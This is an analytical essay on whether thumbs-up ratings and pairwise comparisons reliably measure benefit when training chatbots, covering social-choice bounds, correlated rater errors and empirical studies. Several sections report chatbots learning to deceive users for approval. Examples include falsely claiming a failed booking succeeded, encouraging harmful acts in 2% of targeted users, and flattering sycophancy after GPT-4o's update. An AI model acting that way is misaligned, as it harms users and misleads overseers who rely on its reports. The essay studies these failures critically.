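Suppose c appears a thousand times as often as a or b in the comparison data. The scores of a and b then depend almost entirely on their comparisons with c, and b does slightly better in these, so the reward model ranks b above a. This would be harmless if the chatbot could learn to produce c, but suppose the base model almost never gives c and the limit stops training from changing that. The chatbot then learns to give b, which does a fifth as much good as a. At η = 10, similar numbers can make the loss more than 600-fold.

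Nash learning avoids the mistake because it compares only chatbots that stay within the limit. Its result therefore depends on the direct contest between a and b, which a wins with 70%. RLHF does even worse if the two outputs in a pair aren't drawn independently, because its distortion then has no upper bound at any value of η.

Such a mismatch might occur if developers compared their chatbot's responses with excellent reference answers that it could rarely produce itself. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly penalised RLHF can perform when the compared outputs come from the base model, so the exponential result isn't evidence about that common arrangement.

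Nash learning doesn't supply the missing information either. In the earlier case where only 5 people benefit from both A and B, a majority prefers A when there is no noise, so Nash learning would produce A even though it does net harm.

### Which bounds apply to thumbs

Latifian and colleagues' bounds for one threshold apply directly to binary ratings, provided all raters share a known threshold and each rater's utilities add up to 1. The second condition fits chatbots poorly because it means nobody can find every response useful.

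The results for Nash learning, RLHF and probabilistic voting concern comparisons or rankings, while a thumbs-up also depends on the rater's threshold. But we can treat a noisy rating as a comparison between the output and a fixed alternative whose utility equals that threshold. Person i then approves output a with probability σ(η(u_i(a) − t_i)).

If every threshold is at the bottom of the scale, the Nash bound also applies to thumbs ratings. The approval rate minus one half lies between ℓη × W(a) and Lη × W(a), so the output with the most approval has at least ℓ/L of the best available welfare. The same guarantee holds for a chatbot trained to maximise its average approval rate within a fixed distance of the base model. In the example with a, b and c, approval would be 72% for a and 52% for b. Maximising approval would avoid RLHF's mistake because thumbs ratings don't depend on what else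 is in the pool.

The lower bound carries over too. In the example where 18.7% of people benefit only from a, every output gets 59% approval.

However, this favourable case depends on the demanding condition that no output harms anyone, because the threshold is both at the bottom of the scale and at the point of no benefit. If the threshold is halfway up the scale, people well below it almost always press thumbs-down, whether they gained a little or nothing. At η = 10, the worst-case loss from following the count is then a factor of about 19, compared with 5 for a threshold at the bottom. When there are many outputs, no other rule based only on approval rates can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss.

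### Random noise as information about intensity

These bounds get worse as people become more consistent, because inconsistency is evidence of how much people gain or lose from an output. People who gain a great deal will nearly always approve it, while people who barely gain will sometimes press the wrong button.

Suppose each person approves A or B with probability σ(η × benefit), where benefit is measured in the original units, in which gains and losses are 1 or 3.

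| | First population: A | First population: B | Second population: A | Second population: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| η = 3 | 57% | 48% | 62% | 43% |
| η = 1 | 46% | 58% | 68% | 36% |

At η = 1, the ratings differ between the two populations and rank the outputs correctly in both. At η = 3, the noise is too small to correct the ranking in the first population. Alipour and Goyal connect this to smoothed analysis, a method from computer science for testing whether a worst case survives small random disturbances. Many bad cases for voting rules depend on large numbers of nearly indifferent people all voting the same way, and noise splits their votes.

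This argument works only if errors become rarer as stakes rise, and at the same rate for everyone. Whether they do depends on what causes them. If people misclick one time in ten whatever the stakes, the errors carry no information about intensity. Careless raters' ratings look like those of people with little at stake, even when the raters have a lot to lose, as when a hurried patient misreads medical advice.

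### When the majority reveals the average

In a different reply, Aouad and colleagues accept that recovery is impossible in general and look for conditions that make it possible. They first identify a bias in ordinary reward modelling. When the differences between compared outputs follow a normal distribution, the fitted model is a weighted average of individual preferences. A person's weight depends on how variable their choices are, so people who feel most strongly get the least weight.

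Their remedy, the Sign Estimator, assumes that people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric, meaning that any pattern of deviations is as likely as its opposite. Let d be the difference in average utility between two outputs. The probability that a random person prefers the first is the average of σ(d + e), where e is the difference between that person's deviations for the two outputs. If d is zero, symmetry makes this probability 1/2. Since σ is increasing, the probability is above 1/2 when d is positive and below 1/2 when d is negative. The majority therefore always prefers the output with higher average utility.

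The estimator uses only this fact. Standard training adjusts the gap between two scores to match the observed percentages. The Sign Estimator instead searches for scores that put as many comparisons as possible in the right order, whatever the gaps. Finding the optimum is computationally hard, so the researchers replace the right-or-wrong count with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training. For utilities that are linear in an output's features, they prove that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data.

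The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people. Each was a "digital twin", a language model prompted with a real person's answers to a long survey. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each twin was to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a utility function to each twin, treated the average as the truth, then generated sample choices and compared methods.

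| With 200,000 comparisons | Standard reward model | Sign Estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between estimated and true average utility | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | about 13% | under 8% |

The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the improvement doesn't depend on it holding exactly. The method also did better than an algorithm that sorted people into two, three or five groups and fitted a reward model to each. These results are encouraging, but the "true" utilities come from GPT-4o-mini's choice probabilities. A twin counts as having a strong preference if the model gives one option a high probability, which may have little to do with how much the real person would gain.

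Symmetry also fails in the cases that most worry sceptics, where many people gain slightly and a few lose badly. Aouad and colleagues give such an example themselves, in which a 70% majority has a mild preference and a 30% minority has a strong opposing one. The Sign Estimator would side with the majority here too.

Symmetry supports weaker conclusions from thumbs ratings than from comparisons. With thresholds at zero, more than 50% approval would mean that an output does good on average. But 70% approval for one output and 60% for another wouldn't show that the first is better, because the second might have larger gains and losses. The first would be better if the deviations had the same distribution for every output, which is close to what Pivato assumes.

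### Whether the worst cases are rare

Worst-case bounds describe the most unfavourable population, and real populations may be very different. Boutilier and colleagues therefore also study the average case. They assume that each person's utilities come from the same distribution, one that treats all options alike. This leads to the same rank-based points as Pivato's analysis. They report that several simple rules, including Borda, had very low expected distortion in simulations and on a real data set.

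*Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei 2026) extends the average-case approach to other measures of welfare, including ones that give priority to the worst-off. But treating all options alike, as Weber's model does, makes the options' average welfare nearly equal in a large population. We therefore can't conclude from such results that ratings are safe when one output is systematically much better than another, which is when a mistake loses the most welfare.

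The meaning of "typical" therefore depends on how intensity varies. If each person's gain or loss from each output is an independent draw, as in the previous section's example, 60% approval almost guarantees higher welfare than 45%. But suppose each of the two outputs has its own average gain among approvers and its own average loss among disapprovers, and all four averages are independent and equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. The output with 60% approval is then better only 69% of the time, however many people rate it.

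A study could show which picture is closer to practice. It would collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of several outputs for each of many prompts, from a random sample of the people affected. It would also separately measure how much each person gained or lost, for instance by checking later whether the advice saved them time or money or made them ill. Researchers could then compute how much welfare is lost by always choosing the output with the best count of ratings.

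They should report the whole distribution of losses, since the average could be near 1 even if a few losses were very large. If losses were small on every topic, including medical advice and jokes about minorities, the worst-case bounds would matter little in practice. If large losses clustered in certain topics, developers could measure intensity for those topics and keep counting thumbs for the rest.

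Two further measurements would test the replies directly. Asking the same people to rate the same outputs again, after they had forgotten their first answers, would show whether they rate more consistently when they have more at stake. Comparing the mean and median differences in benefit for each pair of outputs would show how often a majority sides with the less beneficial one.

The outputs should come from chatbots already trained on ratings as well as from base models. Training selects for outputs with high approval, and some of those may be approved because their harms are concentrated on a few people. Such outputs could be rare in a base model but common after training.

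## The view that approval is a poor measure of benefit

People often can't yet know whether an output has helped them, though most of the arguments so far assume that they do. They rate a response seconds after reading it, before they have followed the advice, sent the email or bought the product. They also tend to like responses that flatter or agree with them. And people who are worse off because of a response they never saw can't rate it. If these problems are serious, even a perfect aggregation rule would pick the wrong outputs, because the ratings measure something other than benefit.

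Suppose each person rates an output by the benefit they perceive,

v_i(a) = u_i(a) + b(a) + ε_i(a),

where b(a) is a misjudgement that all raters share and ε_i(a) is an individual error. As the number of raters grows, the individual errors average out, but b(a) stays the same size. Pivato's theorem on noisy scores rules this out by assuming that errors average zero for every output.

If b(a) is the same for every output, it has the same effect as lowering everyone's approval threshold. The problem is more serious when people misjudge some outputs more than others. Suppose an honest response benefits 60% of its readers, who all approve. A flattering one benefits only 50%, but 70% approve because another 20% wrongly think it helped them. If 100 people rate each response, the flattering one gets more approvals about 92% of the time. With 1,000 raters each, this rises to more than 99.99%.

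### Rating before the outcome

The cleanest evidence on timing comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied chatbots that advise shoppers. The shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see which products have it, but the shopper has to ask.

Suppose a purchase is worth +1 if the product has the feature and −1 if it doesn't. After the conversation, the shopper thinks the product has the feature with probability c, while the true probability is q. The shopper expects a benefit of 2c − 1 but on average gets 2q − 1. If c is 0.9 and q is 0.3, they expect +0.8 and get −0.4. A chatbot can raise c, and therefore its rating, by making false claims, but those claims don't change q.

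The proposed remedy is to collect feedback after the outcome. Since waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase and then give feedback based on it. The simulation can contain errors, but it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so misleading optimism doesn't lead to better feedback.

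The researchers trained one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback and another on feedback given after simulated outcomes. In both cases a larger language model stood in for human judges. They then recruited 200 people, 100 for each version, to shop with the chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

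| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | +0.43 | 23% |

True utility is 0 for buying nothing, and −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature. For a product that has the feature, it is the lowest available price divided by the price paid. The two chatbots got almost the same immediate ratings, so thumbs ratings collected at the end of the conversation would probably not have shown a difference between them.

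The experiment is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to reflect a large difference in benefit, but its participants could easily judge the benefit in hindsight. Each purchase had one requirement, and participants learned within minutes whether the product met it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner may not know for years whether the advice was good.

Participants who bought nothing got no further information, so even in hindsight they didn't know whether they had missed a suitable product. If a chatbot talked people out of suitable purchases, average true utility would fall, because buying nothing scores 0 and a suitable purchase scores more. The second rating might not reflect that loss.

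### How training weakens the link between approval and benefit

A measure can work well on ordinary outputs and fail once developers train a model to raise it. Liang and colleagues describe this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being good once it becomes a target. When they trained another model, Llama-2-7B, on immediate feedback, its satisfaction ratings rose steadily while true utility fell below zero.

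An example with three kinds of response shows how this can happen.

| Kind of response | Share of base model's responses | Approval rate | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| Honest and useful | 49% | 70% | +1 |
| Flattering and harmful | 1% | 90% | −1 |

Across the base model's responses, the correlation between approval and benefit is 0.87. A developer who checked this would have good reason to think approval was a safe target. Suppose the developer then trains the chatbot on approval rates, with the usual penalty β for moving away from the base model.

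| Training | Poor | Honest | Flattering | Average approval | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% | 1% | 55% | +0.48 |
| β = 0.2 | 18% | 78% | 4% | 66% | +0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 4% | 83% | 13% | 71% | +0.71 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.1% | 47% | 53% | 80% | −0.05 |
| β = 0.02 | 0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 90% | −1.00 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces poor responses with honest ones. Once few poor responses are left, most of the remaining gain in approval comes from replacing honest responses with flattering ones. Approval rises in every row, so the developer can't tell from the ratings when to stop.

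### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They let Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, talk to users simulated by language models. After each round, they labelled especially well-received conversations thumbs-up and especially badly received ones thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on these labels with KTO.

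In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. The chatbot learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

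The most worrying result came when the researchers made only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users reward harmful encouragement and the other 98% reward sensible advice. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while behaving well with everyone else.

The 98% can't outvote the 2%, because each user rates only their own conversation. A chatbot that can tell users apart can therefore learn what each kind of user approves of. This hardly shows in the overall approval rate. If manipulation raises approval among 2% of users from 20% to 90%, average approval rises by 1.4 percentage points, which a developer might take for a small improvement.

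Two safeguards worked only partly. Adding conventional safety data did little to stop the therapy chatbot, even when that data made up 75% of the training mix. Removing conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful stopped the booking chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users.

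These results show that training on bad ratings can cause harm, but they don't measure how common such ratings are. Williams and colleagues designed the users to reward harm, and they acknowledge that one of their settings was unrealistic. Their models had at most 27 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's leading chatbots. A more capable chatbot might be better at recognising vulnerable users, or its safety training might be harder to undo.

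### The GPT-4o update

Five months after that paper appeared, a much milder version of the problem reached the public. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

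OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and changed how the company used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable responses.

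OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the mistake. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, which was partly why OpenAI released it.

The trial was a weak check because thumbs ratings were among the measures OpenAI used to judge such trials. If training exploits a flaw in a measure, the same measure will make the result look like a success. An independent check would need a different source of information, such as outcomes or the judgement of people the chatbot isn't flattering.

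In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The episode is good evidence that a major developer can mistake approval for benefit. It is weaker evidence about thumbs ratings in particular, because OpenAI made several changes at once and its account doesn't separate their effects.

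### Meta's experiments with hearts and thumbs

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a cleaner comparison from Meta. Researchers there trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight they gave to a classifier's prediction of whether a user would react to a response with a heart. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers then assigned real users to the versions at random, with about a million prompts for each.

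| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Since only about one response in a thousand received a heart, a 28% increase means roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 responses. The 95% confidence interval for this increase runs from about 19% to 37%, and the interval for the 9.7% increase runs from about 1% to 19%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many prompts and some people presumably give hearts much more freely than others. After a correction, the 28% increase would probably still be statistically significant, but the 9.7% increase might not be.

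The chatbots became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. They also started to end conversations too early. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use hearts to close a pleasant conversation. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users whose messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

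The researchers report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the helpfulness scores come from a Bradley-Terry model and have no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores keep their original scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring response about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. Both losses are modest, and they are in annotators' predicted approval, which doesn't directly measure benefit.

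The heart classifier was also poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. The researchers decided it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

Another team at Meta reached a similar conclusion about thumbs ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In a small study, a classifier that predicted thumbs-up reactions largely matched the team's main reward model on which versions were better. But the team found four biases that made such classifiers unsuitable as direct training targets.

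- Users often skip rating a clarifying question and rate the final answer instead, so the classifier prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and goodbyes are common, so the classifier rewards flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier can predict ratings from the type of conversation without judging the response.
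- Users' satisfaction with earlier turns affects the data, so the classifier gives too much weight to the mood of the conversation and too little to the latest response.

The first two biases directly reward worse behaviour, but the other two do not. If every response to a prompt gets the same bonus because the user is enjoying a romantic role-play, the bonus cancels out when training compares those responses. However, the classifier may learn little about quality, or the chatbot may learn to make any conversation resemble the kind that earns high ratings.

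Version 12 showed that optimizing a learned score too hard can reduce user engagement. Its responses scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on a reward model trained on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on one trained on internal conversations. In a week-long trial with real users, Meta's measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%. The previous version had raised the same measure by 18.2%.

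Nie and colleagues blame the failure on reward models that had fitted their training data too closely. Their reward came mainly from annotators' comparisons, so the failure is evidence about learned scores in general more than about thumbs ratings. They then aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. They cite the failure and the four biases as reasons for using thumbs ratings only to help rank candidate responses for later training.

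Even Meta's successful versions may not have left users better off, because engagement isn't the same as benefit. A lonely person might talk to a character for longer because it comforts them or because it discourages them from seeing friends.

### Harms that ratings miss

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They classified each conversation by whether it could distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

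The researchers also analysed a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline. This is what one would expect if people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed or being told what to do.

The finding doesn't show that the highly rated conversations harmed people, because the classification mostly concerns potential harm. People who choose to rate may also differ from those who don't. But some users did report regret after sending personal messages that Claude wrote for them, because they later felt that the words weren't their own. A rating collected when Claude produced the draft would miss that regret.

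Other people can also be harmed. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which Claude called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended what to do about the relationship. The person being judged had no chance to give their side or rate the response. If the judgement is unfair, the user may still approve of it, and asking the user again later wouldn't necessarily help, since they may never find out that it was unfair.

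Even a user who found out might still be happy with the response. As with the misleading sales letter in the first section, counting the harm requires information from or about the other person.

### What ratings can predict

Defenders of user feedback can accept much of this and still argue that ratings are useful. In its account of the failed update, OpenAI notes that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong." Users can tell at once when a link is broken, code won't run or the model refuses to answer a harmless question. Their ratings can detect such failures cheaply and on a scale no team of annotators could match.

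Meta's researchers also examined how new users' reactions on their first day related to whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for factors such as how many prompts they sent. An increase of 10 percentage points in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down.

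These associations are small: if half of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds would raise the share to about 52%. They also don't show that making a chatbot more likeable causes people to stay, because people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often. The randomised test could have addressed this doubt, but its published results cover heart reactions rather than retention. Retention is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because people sometimes return to things that are bad for them.

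The shopping experiment offers a better reply. Higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility among people who used the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes, but the researchers found no significant correlation among people who used the one trained on immediate feedback. This suggests that ratings can be informative as long as the chatbot hasn't learned to exploit them. The two chatbots' immediate ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which suggests that developers can avoid the problem without losing much user satisfaction.

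Some defenders may also object that critics override people's preferences too quickly. Enjoying a compliment is a benefit, and some people sincerely want a chatbot to make decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues allow that their results might reflect a lasting human desire to defer. The objection is reasonable when users remain content after learning the consequences, but it is much weaker when they regret what they did, and it doesn't apply to harm to other people.

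Developers then have to decide how far they can safely use ratings in training. In the example with three kinds of response, light training raised average benefit from 0.48 to 0.74. Choosing among a few candidate responses by rating also limits the damage, because keeping the highest-rated of k responses can make any kind of response at most k times as common. If 1% of responses are flattering and the developer always keeps the highest-rated of four, the share of flattering responses rises to at most 3.9%.

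But this limit applies to a single round. If the developer trains the chatbot to reproduce the selected responses and repeats the process, the share rises to 15% after two rounds, 47% after three and 92% after four. Other scores can slow this down if they penalise flattery, but including them isn't enough. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI combined thumbs ratings with several other signals and still got the balance wrong.

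### Measuring outcomes over months

The study outlined in the previous section would compare ratings with separately measured benefits. A developer could also test how training on ratings changes those benefits by training several versions of a chatbot that differ only in how much weight they give to thumbs, as Meta did with hearts, and randomly assigning users to them for several months. Researchers would then compare approval with later outcomes, such as whether a user's code still worked or whether a user still agreed with a decision made with the chatbot's help.

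If benefit rose with approval at every weight, the critics would be wrong about the range developers use. If benefit rose at first and then fell, as in the earlier example, the trial would show roughly where to stop increasing the weight. If benefit fell from the start, developers should keep thumbs ratings out of training and use them only to find faults.

The trial would also need to be large enough to detect rare harms. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting an average difference of d standard deviations takes about 16/d² people per version. If 2% of users each lose one standard deviation of welfare and nobody else is affected, the average difference is 0.02 standard deviations, so each version needs about 40,000 people. If researchers could identify the vulnerable users in advance, a few dozen of them would be enough, but it would be unethical to give those users a chatbot that researchers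 expected to harm them. It would be safer to randomise the order in which users receive an update the developer already plans to release, and to stop if early outcomes look bad.

A cheaper first step would be to ask the same people to rate a response immediately and again a month later. Some people will change their minds about almost any response, and this needn't affect how responses rank against each other. But the ranking could be wrong if people change their minds much more often about some kinds of response, such as relationship advice that takes the user's side. For those kinds of response, researchers should also try to survey the other people involved, such as the partner or colleague who received a message the chatbot wrote.

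## How much correlation between raters matters

When raters all overrate a flattering response, they make the same mistake, so a thousand of them can mislead a developer as badly as ten. Most shared mistakes are weaker. For example, a popular news story or a confusing line in the annotators' instructions may push many raters slightly in one direction, so their errors are correlated but not identical. Even a slight correlation sharply limits how much a developer can learn from many ratings.

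Raters sometimes agree because an output helps all of them, and a correction that discounted this agreement would discard information about welfare.

### Shared interests and shared errors

Suppose 60% of a city's adults have school-age children. A chatbot's guide to local schools helps all of these parents and wastes everyone else's time. The parents' interests are highly correlated, but a developer who asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults to rate the guide will still usually find an approval rate within 3 percentage points of 60%. Picking one parent doesn't make the next person picked more likely to be a parent, so each rating is an independent observation.

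If the developer asks 1,000 people at the school gates instead, approval will be close to 100%. Every rating is accurate, but these people share an interest that the city as a whole doesn't. Or suppose the guide gives the wrong deadline for school applications. Most parents will believe the date and approve, so even a random sample of parents will share that error.

Correlation between raters' errors is the concern, not correlation between their votes. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, gives the example of two perfectly reliable voters, who always vote alike but have no errors to correlate. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes would agree on 68% of outputs. If half the outputs are sound, their votes would have a correlation of 0.36, even though their errors are uncorrelated. High agreement between raters can reflect skill,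 shared interests or shared mistakes.

### The effective number of raters

Score each thumbs-up as 1 and each thumbs-down as 0. A rating's error is the difference between this score and the approval rate the developer wants to know, such as the rate among all affected people if they judged their own benefit correctly. Suppose that errors average zero over the shared influences that might be at work, that each has variance s², and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of n ratings then has variance

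(1/n²) × [ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²] = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The average of m independent ratings has variance s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters, which is the number of independent raters who would give an equally precise average:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

| Actual raters | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
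| 1,000 | 91 | 20 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

As n grows, m approaches a limit of 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.05, a thousand raters provide about as much information as 20 independent raters, and a million provide hardly any more.

About 2,400 independent ratings are enough to estimate an approval rate near one half to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the correlation between raters (ρ) is even 0.05, the margin of error can't fall below about 22 points, however many ratings are collected. A correlation of that size arises when a shared influence typically moves the approval rate up or down by 11 points.

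Shared error also makes rankings less reliable, unless it is the same for every output. In the earlier example, output A leads output B by 60% to 45%. Suppose each output has its own normally distributed shared error, with ρ = 0.05, and the developer had no prior reason to expect either output to lead. The output with the 15-point lead then has the higher true approval rate only about 83% of the time, no matter how many people rate both.

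Pivato's earlier theorem on noisy scores has the same weakness because it assumes independent errors. In its worked example, errors have a variance of 5, and the developer accepts a shortfall of 0.2 in average welfare. If errors had a correlation of 0.05, the standard deviation of an output's average error would be at least 0.5, however large the population.

The formula also covers pairwise comparisons, with 1 standing for a preference for one output and 0 for a preference for the other.

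### Jury theorems without independence

Condorcet's theorem is that the majority in a large group of competent voters is almost surely right. According to Pivato, Ladha showed in 1992 that this still holds when voters are correlated, if the average covariance between them is small enough. Pivato's theorem extends this result to many other voting rules, including the Borda count, which ordinary reward models follow.

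For a yes-or-no question, the argument resembles the derivation above. The variance of the average vote is roughly the average variance of a single vote divided by the number of voters, n, plus the average covariance between pairs of voters. If both terms shrink to zero as the group grows, the average vote approaches its expected value. The majority in a large group is then almost certainly right, provided each voter's expected vote favours the right answer by at least some fixed margin.

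This condition allows strong correlation between people who know each other. Pivato proves that if voters' errors are correlated only with those of their direct contacts in a social network, the average covariance approaches zero as the population grows, provided the average number of contacts grows more slowly than the population. Suppose each of a million raters has 100 contacts, with an error correlation of 0.2 between contacts and none between strangers. The effective number of raters is then 1,000,000 / (1 + 100 × 0.2), or nearly 48,000, which is far below a million but still large.

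The result still holds when a few people have very many connections, as long as the average number of connections stays low enough. It also holds when the votes of more distant acquaintances are correlated, if the correlation fades fast enough with distance to offset the growing number of people at each distance. With discussion before voting, the result still holds in the limit of many voters if no individual has too much influence over the discussion.

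A source that everyone uses is a more serious problem for AI ratings. Annotators who have never met may all read the same instructions, and users may all check a claim with the same search engine. Adding raters doesn't reduce this kind of correlation.

In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (2004), jurors respond to a shared body of evidence instead of directly to the truth. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading.

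Suppose raters judge a medical claim by reading the same web page, which has a 10% chance of being misleading. Each rater independently interprets the page correctly 70% of the time, so each is right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. As more raters are added, the majority's accuracy approaches 90% but can't exceed it. If the claim was initially as likely to be true as false, even a million ratings can't make the developer more than 90% sure. A developer who needs 95% certainty must find other evidence. Dietrich and List draw the same conclusion about juries, which may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt however large they are.

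The correlation between errors in this example is only 0.064, but that number doesn't determine how reliable the majority is. If raters were instead right 78% of the time on half of all outputs and 54% of the time on the other half, their average accuracy would again be 66% and the correlation would again be 0.064. Yet the majority of a large group would almost always be right, because accuracy never falls below one half. The effective number of raters is about 16 in both cases. It measures the precision of an approval rate, but predicting how often a majority will be wrong requires knowing more about the shared influences.

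The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension behind these results between assuming that voters' errors are independent and assuming that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Errors become independent only once we hold fixed every influence the voters share, but in some of the resulting situations the shared evidence is misleading and most voters are more likely to be wrong. A theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore assumes only that voters' accuracy exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. Under this assumption, larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side.

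### When people agree because they want the same thing

If ratings correctly show who gains and who loses, they don't need to be corrected for correlation between raters. What matters is how much each person has at stake. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2017) attributes the general version of this result to *One Stake One Vote*, a working paper by the economist Marc Fleurbaey.

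Let x_i be +1 if person i gains from an output and −1 if they lose, and let w_i be the size of the gain or loss. If the output is shown, total welfare changes by the sum of w_i × x_i. If each person's vote has weight w_i, the weighted majority approves the output exactly when this sum is positive. Weighted majority voting therefore makes the right choice for every pattern of gains and losses, so it also does best on average, whatever the correlation between people's interests. Unlike Pivato's utilitarian theorems, this result doesn't require a large population or any randomness.

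With these weights, output A gets 60 × 1 = 60 votes in favour and 40 × 3 = 120 against, while B gets 135 in favour and 55 against. The weighted vote correctly rejects A and accepts B.

The same reasoning works for comparisons, but each person needs a separate weight for each pair of outputs, equal to the difference the choice makes to that person. In the version of the example where only 5 people benefit from both outputs, A wins an unweighted vote by 55 to 45. With weights, A gets 55 × 2 = 110 votes and B gets 5 × 2 + 40 × 6 = 250. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, prove that weighting every pairwise vote this way ranks all the options correctly. Their theorem also covers moral views that give extra importance to gains for people who are worse off, if the weights include that importance.

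When everyone has the same stake, the weights are equal and simple majority rule is best. Rae and Taylor proved this for independent voters, but Nakada and colleagues explain that it holds for any pattern of correlation.

These theorems assume that people vote according to their interests. If 30 of the 40 people harmed by A wrongly believe that it helped them, the weighted vote becomes 60 + 90 = 150 in favour and 30 against. The weights must also come from another source, since thumbs ratings don't record them.

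Shared interests can even be a reason to give a group's verdict more weight. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) study unions in which one representative votes for each district. They examine which voting weights maximise total expected utility, and how those weights depend on district size and the correlation between people's preferences.

A developer who reduced each country's ratings to a single yes or no would also have to decide how much weight to give each country's verdict. Suppose a country has 10,000 affected people, each with a stake of 1. If they all have the same interest, a yes means a net gain of 10,000, so the weight should be 10,000. If each person is independently as likely to gain as to lose, the winning side leads by only about 80 people on average, so the weight should be about 80. But if they all agree because they made the same mistake, their 10,000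 ratings contain no more information than one.

The right response to agreement therefore depends on its cause, which the ratings don't record.

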